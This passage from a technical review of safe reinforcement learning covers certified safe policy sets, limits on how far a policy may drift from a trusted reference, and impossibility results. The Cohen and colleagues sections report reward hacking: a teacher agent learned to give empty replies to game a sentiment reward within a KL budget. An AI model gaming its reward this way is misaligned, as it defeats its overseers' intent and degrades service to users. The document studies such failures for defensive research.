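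A machine with only one task doesn't need to learn the dynamics everywhere. SageDynX, the paper's second algorithm, compares the best reward a pessimistic policy is sure to earn with the best reward any optimistic policy might earn, and stops exploring once the two are close. After each new measurement, it replans from the machine's current state, while keeping a certified route back to the safe set as a backup.

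### Safe policies that exploration cannot reach

The theorem covers only the connected part of the true set. A policy belongs to this part if a continuous path of policies, all safe with margin ε, links it to a policy in the pessimistic set.

Suppose a racing car can take a bend safely at up to 80 km/h, and also above 140 km/h, where the air presses it down hard enough to keep it on the road. At speeds in between, it slides off. The car starts at 60 km/h and gradually works up to 80. Its measurements fit two models, one with strong downforce and one with weak. Taking the bend at 150 km/h is safe under the first model and unsafe under the second, while 90 or 100 km/h is unsafe under both. No run through the bend that is safe under both models would show which one is correct, so an algorithm that certified 150 km/h from these data would cause a crash if the downforce were weak.

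But if the car can safely reach 150 km/h on a straight, it can measure the downforce there and perhaps rule out the weak model. The fast line through the bend would then enter the pessimistic set without the car having to try the speeds in between. The definition of the pessimistic set allows such jumps, but the theorem does not guarantee them.

Vignola and colleagues point out that a smaller margin can also connect groups of safe policies that a larger one separates. If the only path between two groups passes within 0.01 of a constraint, requiring a margin of 0.02 removes that path.

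### What the engineer supplies

Prajapat and colleagues assume that the engineer can provide:

- an initial safe set of states, with a policy that keeps the machine inside it under every plausible model, and a way to steer between any two of its states in a limited number of steps;
- the constraints, such as the positions of walls and the largest permitted speed;
- regular dynamics, with known bounds on their norm, on how fast they vary and on the noise.

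SageDynX also requires the dynamics inside the safe set to be known to within ε_c from the start. To find the starting safe set, the SageDynX paper suggests drawing several plausible models and finding one energy-like function, called a Lyapunov function, that decreases under all of them near a resting point. The machine then cannot leave the region where this function is small. The starting safe set can thus be computed from earlier data, but only if those data already describe the dynamics well near the resting point.

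Murali and colleagues study the reverse case, in which the effect of each move on the rover's position is known but the safety of the ground is not. They compute pessimistic and optimistic sets of safe states on a grid. The rover travels through the pessimistic set to places bordering ground that is only in the optimistic set, choosing the place where the estimate of safety is least certain. The method requires a safe starting area and a known limit on how quickly safety changes with distance. In tests on artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, it found nearly three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, without violating the safety constraint.

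### Drone and racing car simulations

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated drone and a simulated racing car, with ten random seeds each. The drone, which had six state variables, had to trace a heart-shaped path in wind while staying within limits on its position, angle and speed. The car, which had four state variables, had to follow an elliptical track without leaving it. In both tests, the planner checked each sequence of inputs against 15 sampled models. The car's planner took 32 milliseconds on average to compute a sequence, about half of the 60-millisecond time step.

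Neither the drone nor the car broke a constraint. To measure performance, the researchers added up the distance at each step between the machine and one controlled with perfect knowledge of the dynamics. SageDynX's total was about a tenth of the totals for two alternatives, one that never updated its model and one that explored without regard to the task, for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car, before starting to follow the path.

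The drone and car problems were easier than the general case in the theorem. Each model was a weighted sum of features that the researchers chose, 21 for the drone and nine for the car, so only the weights were unknown. The drone also started with 256 measurements on a grid over its whole permitted range, and the car with 64 near its starting point. In a third test, with a pendulum and a squared exponential kernel, SageDynX also came much closer to the ideal path than a controller that did not learn.

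The implementation also departed from the proof, which requires tighter constraints because a finite sample of models can miss the worst one. The researchers skipped this tightening and instead adjusted the number of samples until the samples seemed to cover the possible trajectories well. Ten runs had no violations, but at 95% confidence that result is consistent with a violation rate of up to 26%.

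### Exploring first, or exploring while earning reward

Other algorithms use the same two sets but limit the expected cost and return the machine to a starting state after each episode. They differ mainly in how they explore. Suppose the delivery robot receives a reward of 1.0 for slow driving, 0.8 for slow driving with test braking and 2.0 for fast driving. If it always chooses the certified policy with the highest reward, it will keep driving slowly without testing the brakes and never learn whether fast driving is safe.

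ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by exploring first. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the reward and runs the certified policy that passes through the most uncertain states and actions. In this example, that is the policy with test braking. ActSafe adds a new policy to the set if the worst-case cost of some certified policy, plus a bound on how much the difference between the two policies' actions could add, is within the limit. It then maximises the reward within the enlarged set.

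The theorem guarantees that every episode is safe. It also guarantees that the policy chosen after enough exploration earns a reward within ε of the best in the set reachable with a given number of expansions. The required number of episodes grows at least with the sixth power of their length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. The reward guarantee doesn't cover the exploration itself, during which the robot may earn very little reward and may use episodes to learn about parts of the building that it will never need to cross.

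SOOPER, the January 2026 algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, avoids a separate expansion stage. As noted earlier, its cautious prior policy takes over when the forecast total cost reaches the limit. The new policy trains in simulation on the learned model, and maximises

E[ Σ γ^t ( r̃(s_t, a_t) + λ‖σ_n(s_t, a_t)‖ ) ],

where σ_n is the model's uncertainty and λ is the weight on exploring. The modified reward r̃ equals the ordinary reward until the cautious policy would take over. At that point the simulated trajectory ends with a final payment, a low estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the takeover if it can earn more by staying in control.

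In the example, if test braking reveals one unit of uncertainty and λ = 0.3, test braking is worth 1.1 and the robot chooses it over slow driving. Once the grip is known, the bonus disappears and the robot drives fast if that is safe. With λ = 0.1, test braking is worth 0.9 and the robot never tries it. Wendl and colleagues derive a value of λ that is large enough for their proof.

SOOPER also has a stronger proven guarantee about reward. Cumulative regret is the total amount by which the policies fall short of the best safe policy over all episodes. SOOPER's cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall tends to zero. This guarantee covers the reward earned during learning, which ActSafe's theorem does not.

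In return, the prior policy must meet a demanding condition. It must respect the limit under every initially plausible model, and its expected cost from every state must be no higher than that of the best safe policy. A prior policy trained on a fixed dataset might meet this condition in familiar states but not in states that only the new policy reaches, where the prior policy may have to take over.

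### Checking a sample of the plausible models

Finding the worst of infinitely many models is usually intractable. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Vignola and colleagues instead draw M models at random from a Gaussian process before learning starts. After each episode they clip each model to the current confidence bounds. A policy π is then certified if

J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every sampled model f_m.

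The extra margin Δ allows for the difference between the true model and the nearest sample. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy that passes this test is safe in every episode, so the policies that pass form a certified set.

The proof requires at least one sample to lie within a small distance ζ of the true model everywhere. Let p be a lower bound on the chance that a single sample does so. All M samples miss with probability at most (1 − p)^M, so it is enough to choose

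M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), with p = exp( −m(B²/2 + φ(ζ)) ).

Here m is again the number of state variables, and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. Even if φ(ζ) were zero, a problem with four state variables, B = 2 and δ = 0.05 would require about 8,900 samples. With B = 3, it would require about 197 million.

The margin depends on ζ as well:

Δ = ζ · √m · T² · C_max / σ,

where T is the number of steps in an episode and C_max the largest cost of a step. For four state variables, 100 steps, a largest cost of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, keeping Δ below 1 requires ζ to be less than 0.000005. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples can be large and report that far fewer are enough in practice. Their experiments with Gaussian processes used 30.

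They also replace the exploration bonus with a constraint. The algorithm picks the policy with the highest reward among those expected to encounter at least a set amount of uncertainty. If the delivery robot has to encounter at least half a unit of uncertainty per trip, it tests its brakes no matter how large the reward for driving slowly. Exploration ends when no certified policy can meet the requirement. According to their theorem, the certified set then contains all of the connected part of the true safe set, up to a margin, and the final policy's reward is within ε of the best in that part.

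### Results in simulation and on a real car

The experiments covered robot navigation, a remote-controlled racing car, and two standard control problems in which a motor has to swing up a pendulum or a pole on a cart. "SBSRL" in the table is the sampling-based method.

| Method and task | Safety during learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe, pendulum and cart-pole | No costs during exploration | Lower than when ignoring uncertainty |
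| ActSafe, navigation from camera images | Far fewer violations than earlier methods | Slightly below the best earlier method |
| ActSafe, navigation with rare rewards | One violation, in one of three tasks | Well above a version that only seeks reward |
| SOOPER, five simulated tasks | Within the limit in all five | Equal to or above other methods that stayed safe |
| SOOPER, real car, five seeds | Within the limit throughout | About twice that of the prior policy |
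| SBSRL, pendulum | No violations | −185 to −196 |
| SBSRL, cart-pole | No violations with two of three sampling methods | About −275 |
| SBSRL, real car, three seeds | Within the limit throughout | Higher than that of the prior policy |

Versions of ActSafe and SBSRL that used only the average model broke the limits on the pendulum and the cart-pole, which is good evidence that accounting for uncertainty matters. In the pendulum task, SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

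In five simulated tasks, SOOPER started from policies trained under different dynamics, as happens when a robot moves from a simulator to the real world. It also balanced a pole using only greyscale images and stayed within the limit. On the real car, it started from a simulator policy and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Vignola and colleagues used the same type of car but started from recorded drives. They measured cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so a policy within the limit could still touch an obstacle.

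Even their experiments with Gaussian processes, which tested three sampling methods, departed from the theory. The method used in the proof had no violations. A second method, which draws new models after each episode, broke the cart-pole limit of 1.5. The reported mean and standard deviation imply that only one of the five seeds exceeded the limit, by 0.13. The main comparisons used a third method, which draws a new prediction at every step instead of following one model throughout. It also had no violations, but the theorem does not cover it.

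### When neural networks replace calibrated models

The computing time of Gaussian processes (GPs) grows with the cube of the number of data points, so for the real car and for camera images the researchers used ensembles, which are groups of neural networks trained to make the same predictions. The algorithm treats the model as uncertain where the networks disagree. Vignola and colleagues used five networks and state that this version "does not inherit the GP theorems".

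The theorems require a set of models that contains the true one with high probability, and five networks may not provide such a set. Suppose each network is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the cost of a given policy, independently of the others. All five then underestimate it 1 time in 32. Of 1,000 policies just over the limit, about 31 would look safe under every network, and an algorithm searching for high reward may well pick one of them. Real ensembles can do worse because their errors are rarely independent.

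One suggestion, from As and colleagues, is to recalibrate such models by rescaling their uncertainty until, for example, 90% intervals contain 90% of the outcomes in held-out data. This corrects the uncertainty on average in familiar situations, but a new policy may reach situations that the held-out data don't cover.

SOOPER penalizes uncertainty instead of searching for the worst model, and its theorem specifies how large the penalty must be. With seven state variables, a discount factor of 0.99, noise of 0.1, a confidence multiplier of 2, and costs and kernel values of at most 1, the penalty is about 7,200 per unit of uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add 7.2 to the forecast cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1. The cautious policy would therefore take over almost immediately unless the model were extremely accurate.

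A neural network with random initial weights also cannot certify a first policy. In the camera experiments, As and colleagues let every method first collect data for 200,000 steps without penalising unsafe behaviour, and reported safety only after that. They compare this to collecting data under supervision. These steps made up less than 5% of all the data, but a real robot would need some other protection during them.

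*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, an algorithm that trains a safety filter in simulation to keep the robot away from failures. It also treats states where the model ensemble is too uncertain as failures, and penalises the filter for blocking more actions than necessary. In each state, the filter divides the possible actions into allowed and forbidden ones, and replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. The filter becomes less restrictive as new data make more of the environment familiar. The engineer supplies a definition of failure and some initial data. The paper does not claim to produce a calibrated set.

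Eisele and colleagues write that safety carries over to the real environment only to the extent that the model is accurate in the region treated as certain. On a cart-pole task and a simulated two-legged walker, Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established methods. If an established method fails 1,000 times, a hundredfold reduction still leaves ten failures, which may be acceptable for a small robot on a padded floor but not for a car on a public road.

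## Limiting how far a new policy may move from a trusted one

A learned model of the environment is least reliable for policies that behave very differently from those that produced its data. Many methods avoid such policies by keeping the new policy close to a trusted reference policy. The safe set then contains every policy within a maximum distance of the reference, and the engineer must choose that distance.

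When the reference is well within the cost limit, a calculation can settle this. Suppose the reference causes harm in 2% of episodes and the limit is 5%. The answer depends on how the engineer measures the difference between the two policies' probabilities for whole episodes:

| Measure | What it compares | Largest distance that guarantees at most 5% harm |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | The largest difference in the probability of any event | 0.03 |
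| Likelihood ratio | How many times more likely any episode becomes | 2.5 |
| KL divergence | The average logarithm of the likelihood ratio under the new policy | 0.016 nats |

KL divergence is the usual choice for language models. Its formula is KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a)/π₀(a) ), and its unit is the nat.

All three distances are small because they allow for the worst case, in which every change makes harm more likely. A ratio of 2.5, spread over an episode of 50 actions, lets the new policy raise the probability of each action by less than 2%. If the reference policy were exactly at the cost limit, the new policy could not differ from it at all. An engineer who knows which actions caused the harm can safely allow much larger changes to the others.

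Most methods leave the user to find the distance limit by trial and error, which means running policies that may be unsafe. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit using data that the trusted policy has already produced.

### Capping the likelihood ratio

The method needs a reference policy π₀ and an optimised policy π₁, which can come from any training method. It combines them with the formula

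π_β(a|x) ∝ min( π₁(a|x), β·π₀(a|x) ),

where x is the context, such as a user's question, and a is the action, such as an answer. The cap β limits how many times more probable an action may be than under the reference. A final step rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For three actions and β = 2, the calculation is:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
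| Reference | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Optimised | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Cap (twice the reference) | 1.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| Smaller of optimised and cap | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| After dividing by 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1 |

The cap cuts C from 0.50 to 0.10, and rescaling raises it to 0.17. B and C both end up at 3.3 times their reference probability, so β does not bound the final ratio. Raising β from 0.25 to 10 moves the result from exactly the reference to exactly the optimised policy. An action that the reference never takes keeps a probability of zero at any β, so the method cannot introduce new actions.

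The system can act on the combined policy by rejection sampling. It draws an action from the optimised policy, accepts it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π₁), and draws again after a rejection. In the example it accepts every A and B but only one C in five, so it needs 1.7 draws on average. When β is small, drawing from the reference takes fewer attempts. Rejection sampling is useful when the actions are whole texts or molecules, because there are too many to list and rescale their probabilities. It also lets a team reuse the same two policies under different cost limits without retraining.

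### Choosing the cap from the reference policy's data

The team first records a set of the reference policy's actions and their costs. It can then use importance weighting to estimate the cost for any β from these records. But picking the largest β with an acceptable estimate would favour values whose cost was underestimated by chance.

Conformal risk control, a method from 2024, solves a simpler version of this problem. Suppose a system lists possible diagnoses, and the cost is 1 if the list omits the right one. A longer list can never raise the cost. If a new case comes from the same source as n past cases, each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the new one. The expected cost of the new case is therefore the average over all n + 1. Its own cost is still unknown, so the method substitutes the largest possible cost, B, and picks the shortest list for which

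(ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ d,

where ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ are the costs of the past cases and d is the cost limit. The expected cost of the new case is then at most d.

Conformal Policy Control gives each recorded case the weight wᵢ = π_β(aᵢ|xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ) and requires

( Σ wᵢℓᵢ + w_max·B ) / ( Σ wᵢ + w_max ) ≤ d,

where w_max is the largest weight that a new action could have. Suppose the reference in the example made 100 decisions, choosing A 80 times, B 15 times and C five times. Two of the five Cs caused harm, with a cost of 1, and nothing else did. If the limit is 10%, the condition holds for β up to 2.1. Without the imaginary worst case, it would hold up to 3.3. With 1,000 decisions in the same proportions, it holds up to 3.1, so the price of caution falls as data accumulate.

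The algorithm starts from the smallest β, increases it step by step, and stops before the first value that fails. The direction matters because a policy's expected cost, unlike the cost of a diagnosis list, can rise and then fall as β grows. Suppose B is the only harmful action and causes harm 20% of the time. The expected cost is then 3% under the reference, 10% at β = 2 and 6% under the optimised policy. With a limit of 8% and plenty of data, the search stops near β = 1.1 and never reaches the optimised policy, even though that policy is safe.

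### An average guarantee with an extra term

Stopping at the first failure reduces the bias from choosing β with the same data, but does not remove it. For a related procedure that tunes a threshold instead of a policy, Prinster and colleagues construct a small example in which the expected cost is 1.5 times the limit. Their theorem for policies therefore has an extra term:

expected cost ≤ d + max(d, B − d)·ε.

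Here ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when a different observation replaces one of those used for calibration. If d = 0.10, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the guarantee is 14.5% instead of 10%. The theorem does not give a value for ε. In the example with 100 decisions, β would have been 3.6 instead of 2.1 if one of the two harmful outcomes had been harmless. With 1,000 decisions, the same kind of change moves β by only about 7%.

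The theorem also requires exact weights, which account for every order in which the data could have arrived. These take too long to compute, so the implementation treats all past policies as one mixture and estimates w_max from a sample of actions. The experiments test this approximation.

Even with ε = 0, the guarantee is weaker than that of a certified set, because the expected cost is an average over possible calibration datasets as well as over new cases. If half of the datasets lead to a policy with a 5% cost and half to one with a 15% cost, the average is 10% and the guarantee holds, although half of the policies are unsafe. A team has only one calibration dataset and may use the resulting policy thousands of times.

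Markov's inequality can use the average harm rate to bound the chance that a single policy is much more harmful. If the average is at most 0.5%, the chance that calibration produces a policy with a harm rate above 10% is at most 5%. But with a limit of 0.5%, at least 199 recorded cases, all harmless, are needed before the data support even the reference policy.

### What the method takes as given

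As in the Seldonian procedure, the fallback is the reference policy, which must already meet the cost limit. The algorithm returns this policy even if the data suggest that it exceeds the limit. Prinster and colleagues point out that any reasonable baseline meets the requirement if the user sets a loose enough limit, but loosening the limit means accepting more harm. A team that wants a fixed limit has to test the reference policy separately.

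Like the safety test in HC-RLHF, the method assumes that future contexts will resemble the recorded ones. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for shifts and recalibrating.

This assumption also limits the method's use in reinforcement learning, because a robot's actions change the situations it faces next. An engineer could treat a whole trajectory as one action, but the likelihood ratios would then multiply over its steps, as they do in importance weighting.

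Finally, someone has to observe the cost of every recorded action, and a learned cost model would again bring in its own errors.

### Results on medical answers, data selection and sequence design

The medical experiment tests the related procedure for thresholds, not the cap on the likelihood ratio. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered questions from four medical collections, and GPT-4o split each answer into separate claims. The system removed claims whose confidence score was below a threshold. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. This share can rise when a stricter threshold removes true claims.

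Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims stayed within each limit tested, from 0.5% to 10%. The procedure kept at least as many true claims as *Learn then Test*, and often many more. Some of this advantage comes from the procedure's weaker guarantee, which limits the share of false claims on average, whereas *Learn then Test* limits it with high probability. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged which claims were false by comparing them with reference answers, so the result depends on its accuracy.

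The active learning experiment did test the cap. An algorithm started with 48 records and added ten more, one at a time, to improve its predictions. It favored records with uncertain predictions. The three datasets covered robot arm movements, noise from aircraft wings and the use of medical care. None had a safety constraint, so the researchers created one by marking unusual records as more likely to be infeasible. With a 20% limit on infeasible choices, the method kept the rate at the limit while prediction error fell. In some cases it predicted better than the unconstrained algorithm. One likely reason is that infeasible records had noisier labels in this experiment, so avoiding them gave the algorithm better data.

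The biomolecular task used artificial scoring functions that imitate the design of molecules such as antibodies. Each design was a sequence of 32 symbols, and was infeasible if it contained certain pairs of neighbouring symbols. The reference was a small language model trained on pairs of similar sequences in which the second scored higher. The researchers then improved it over 20 rounds of preference training. The share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80% without the cap, but the researchers could control this share when they applied the cap and changed the limit.

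Limiting the failure rate to somewhat above 60% slightly improved the best designs compared with no limit, probably because the search wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences. Letting more than half of all attempts fail is reasonable when a failure wastes only one computer evaluation. These results are little evidence of how much improvement the method allows when the limit has to be 1%.

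Another test used an artificial two-dimensional search problem with a 40% limit on violations. An established method exceeded the limit at all three settings of its randomness. Using data to cap how far the new policy could move from the trusted one brought violations below the limit at every setting, with similar or better rewards.

### Limiting harm to each person treated

Sometimes nobody can observe whether an action caused harm, even afterwards. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, study rules that decide who should receive a treatment. Their reference policy is to treat nobody. A treatment that helps 60% of people and harms the other 40% by the same amount improves the average outcome, but a doctor may still consider it unacceptable. Jin and Egami therefore limit the probability that the rule treats someone who would have done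 better without treatment.

A patient either receives the treatment or does not, so nobody sees both outcomes. Jin and Egami count everyone in an earlier randomised experiment whom the treatment could have harmed: treated people with bad outcomes, who might have done well without it, and untreated people with good outcomes, who might have done badly with it. This count includes many people whom the treatment would not have harmed, so it is a cautious estimate of harm.

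For a new patient, the method compares the expected benefit with the possible harm. It then counts the possibly harmed people in the earlier data for whom this comparison looked at least as favourable, and calculates

p = (1 + that count) / (1 + number of people in the calibration data).

Under the rule, the patient receives the treatment if p is at or below the limit. With 199 people in the calibration data and a count of 12, p is 6.5%, so the patient receives the treatment under a 10% limit. With a count of 25, p is 13% and the patient does not receive it.

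The method reduces unnecessary caution by calibrating on treated people where their outcomes give the tighter bound on harm, and on untreated people elsewhere. It uses predictive models to choose between the two groups and to rank patients. If the models are poor, the rule treats fewer of the people it could help, but the guarantee still holds. The guarantee has no extra term for instability, unlike that of Conformal Policy Control. With observational data, where doctors or patients chose the treatment, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples and only if at least one of two estimated models is accurate.

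In simulations with 500 to 2,000 labelled people and a 10% limit on the harm rate, the method kept the rate close to the limit in four settings. Three alternatives exceeded the limit by a wide margin. One of them assumes that people who do well with treatment also tend to do well without it, but the simulations were designed to make that assumption false.

The guarantee again averages over calibration datasets and over everyone considered for treatment. A rule that treats a random 10% of people therefore meets a 10% limit even if the treatment harms everyone who receives it. The limit controls how many of the people considered are harmed, not the risk to a person who is treated.

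### When the reference is an imitation

Reinforcement learning for language models usually keeps the new policy near a reference model by subtracting λ times the KL divergence between the two from the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says this penalty is the most common way to keep a learned reward accurate, since people usually build the reward from the reference model's outputs. The best policy under the penalty has the same form as in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, with the learned reward R in place of the long-run value. It multiplies each reference probability by exp(R/λ) and rescales the results. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out a weakness of this formula. If the reference gives two outputs the same probability, their relative probability under the new policy depends only on the reward.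 With λ = 0.1 and a reward difference of 0.3, the new policy produces the output with the higher reward about 20 times as often as the other, even if that output is actually worse.

The reference policy can also be flawed. For a language model, it is normally a network trained to predict human text, so it only approximates the people the engineer trusts. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to such an imitator without staying close to the people being imitated.

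For example, suppose a person never takes a certain action, but an imitator takes it with probability 0.001 and otherwise matches the person almost perfectly. A new policy takes the action every time.

| Divergence | Size |
|---|---|
| From the person to the imitator | 0.001 nats |
| From the new policy to the imitator | 6.9 nats |
| From the new policy to the person | Infinite |

Training an imitator makes the first number small, and the KL limit controls the second, but neither controls the third. Even if the new policy is identical to the imitator, so that its divergence from the imitator is zero, its divergence from the person is infinite.

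Conformal Policy Control is less prone to this problem if the team calibrates it on the costs of the imitator's own actions rather than the person's. In the example, recorded cases in which the imitator did something else would not count as evidence about the new policy. The imaginary worst case would receive all the weight, so the search would stop well before reaching that policy. The imitator itself would still have to meet the cost limit.

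### Why a careful imitator leaves room for bad behaviour

Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that observes a trusted person's actions and then serves as the reference for an agent that seeks a high reward. The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No real computer can run this method exactly.

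Their argument starts from any program that predicts the person well. A slightly longer program makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then switches to whatever behaviour earns a high reward. If the change adds Δ bits to the program, the imitator initially gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times as much weight. The two programs make identical predictions until the event, so no earlier data can change their relative weights. When the event occurs, the imitator must still give the high-reward behaviour a share of at least 2^(−Δ). An agent can therefore adopt that behaviour at a cost of at most Δ bits:

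KL ≤ c + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) bits.

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the reward function, E is the new event, and c is a small constant. The last term describes the product of v, the reward that the agent must exceed, and ξ, the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. (The published theorem divides by log 2 where the proof supports multiplying, which gives a looser bound that is also correct.)

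If the change takes 20 bits to describe, the total penalty is at most 13.9 nats, however long the agent keeps up the new behaviour. This bound does not depend on the person's behaviour, so it holds even if the person would never act that way.

More training data helps very little. The agent needs an event that is both new and simple to describe, and a longer history leaves fewer of these. But as the history grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

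The theorem shows that a KL limit may permit a policy with nearly the highest possible reward. Whether that policy is dangerous depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that pushing an imperfect reward close to its maximum tends to produce bad outcomes.

They don't recommend replacing KL divergence with total variation. Even when the trusted policy is known perfectly, a total variation limit of 0.01 lets a new policy move 1% of its probability to an action the trusted policy never takes. A limit on KL divergence at least forbids actions to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

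### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real system by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without further training, served as the reference and wrote the student's replies. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each of these replies, depending on how positive a separate classifier rated it. The researchers set a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

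The agents learned to say little or nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and receives a reward of 0.5, and short turns leave room for more replies. Silence is unlikely under the reference model at first, so the agent uses most of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, the reference model predicts more silence, so staying silent uses almost none of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies.

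A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the reference does in only one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that human teachers repeatedly say nothing in even one in 22,000 real conversations when a student writes something like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is further from human teachers than from the model that imitates them. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above that of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time, and above that of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

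In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty turns were about as common as in shorter ones for the 10-nat agents and more common for the 20-nat agents, even though the average divergence per token was lower. An engineer who looks only at the divergence per token could therefore miss a lasting change if the divergence that produced it occurred at the start.

The evidence comes from three runs with 20 nats and three with 10, after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run in which the agent had learned too little. The agent's unhelpful silence is also far from catastrophic. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, with only a small KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether the highest-reward policies are generally simple.

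### Changing the reward or the imitator

Some later work tries to make the reward harder to exploit, so that training depends less on the KL limit. The 2026 paper on gradient regularisation adds a penalty that steers training towards policies where small changes have little effect on the reward, since the reward tends to be more accurate there. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to give low scores to unfamiliar responses. Policies did much better with a KL limit when trained on an ordinary reward model, but did better without one when trained on the pessimistic model. These results are evidence about reward errors, but a policy that scores well can still break a cost limit that the reward does not measure.

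Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead. Theirs keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose two models remain plausible:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | |
| Model 2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

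The probabilities add up to only 0.90, and the imitator uses the remaining 0.10 to ask a person what to do. If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, so any policy within a given KL distance of the imitator is within the same distance of the person. The imitator then also gives zero probability to any action the person never takes, so no policy within a finite KL distance of the imitator can take that action. The true model stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ if the engineer makes the set large enough. The size needed depends on how much weight the true model had at the start.

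The agent may have to stop and ask for help, although the probability of this tends to zero over time. It also can't use a very good strategy that no person would try.

Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that a group of separately trained networks might approximate the set of plausible models. But they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

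## Learning when no safe policy is known

Most of the methods described so far need a safe starting point, such as a trusted reference policy, a safe controller setting or a harmless default action. A new kind of machine, or an old one in an unfamiliar place, may have no such starting point. An algorithm can still return an empty set of certified policies, but an agent that has to act cannot use it.

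### Two environments that fit the same data

Suppose a robot must choose between two corridors, one leading to the loading bay and the other to an open lift shaft. The shaft is on the left in environment 1 and on the right in environment 2. If nothing in the robot's data distinguishes the corridors, any algorithm sends it left with the same probability p in both environments. The robot then falls with probability p in environment 1 and 1 − p in environment 2. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so no algorithm can guarantee a risk below 50% in both environments.

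Neither more data of the same kind nor a better analysis of them would help. If the robot can wait at the junction without harm, waiting is a known safe policy, but the robot could wait forever without learning which corridor is safe.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls a similar example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Researchers avoid the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge of what is safe, or that it can get help.

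### A safe set that never grows

Even an agent with a harmless default action can get stuck. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) studies an agent that chooses one action per round and then receives a noisy measurement of how safe that action was. With high probability, the agent must stay within an unknown safety limit in every round. Its regret is its total shortfall from the best action that is safe in every round.

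Suppose a drug's side effect is an unknown multiple of the dose and must not exceed 10. If the only dose known to be safe is zero, the agent has to start there. But a dose of zero has no side effect whatever the multiple is, so the agent learns nothing and can never justify a higher dose, even if the true multiple is 1 and every dose up to 10 is safe. If the best safe dose gives 1 more reward per round than no dose, regret grows by 1 every round.

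Sridharan and Yoo prove a general version. Suppose the agent knows exactly how safe every action in its set is, but every action outside the set could be unsafe. Suppose also that the best action in the set is worse than the best safe action by at least c per round. Then any algorithm that stays safe in every round has regret of at least cT after T rounds. These conditions can hold when a band of unsafe actions separates the known safe actions from better ones.

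A slightly larger starting set can be enough. If doses up to 2 are known to be safe, the multiple is at most 5, and the agent can estimate it more and more precisely by measuring repeatedly at a dose of 2. For linear limits like this one, Sridharan and Yoo give an algorithm whose regret is at most about (m/b)√T, where m is the number of dimensions and b is the size of the known safe range. The obstacle also disappears if the agent only has to keep its total violation small compared with the number of rounds, because it can then try actions that might be unsafe.

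### Safety from the first episode

The same conflict arises in CMDPs. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) studies CMDPs in which the rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, while the costs follow a fixed but unknown distribution. It cites a 2022 result by Bernasconi and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can be safe in every episode with high probability and also have regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This result holds even for problems with a single state.

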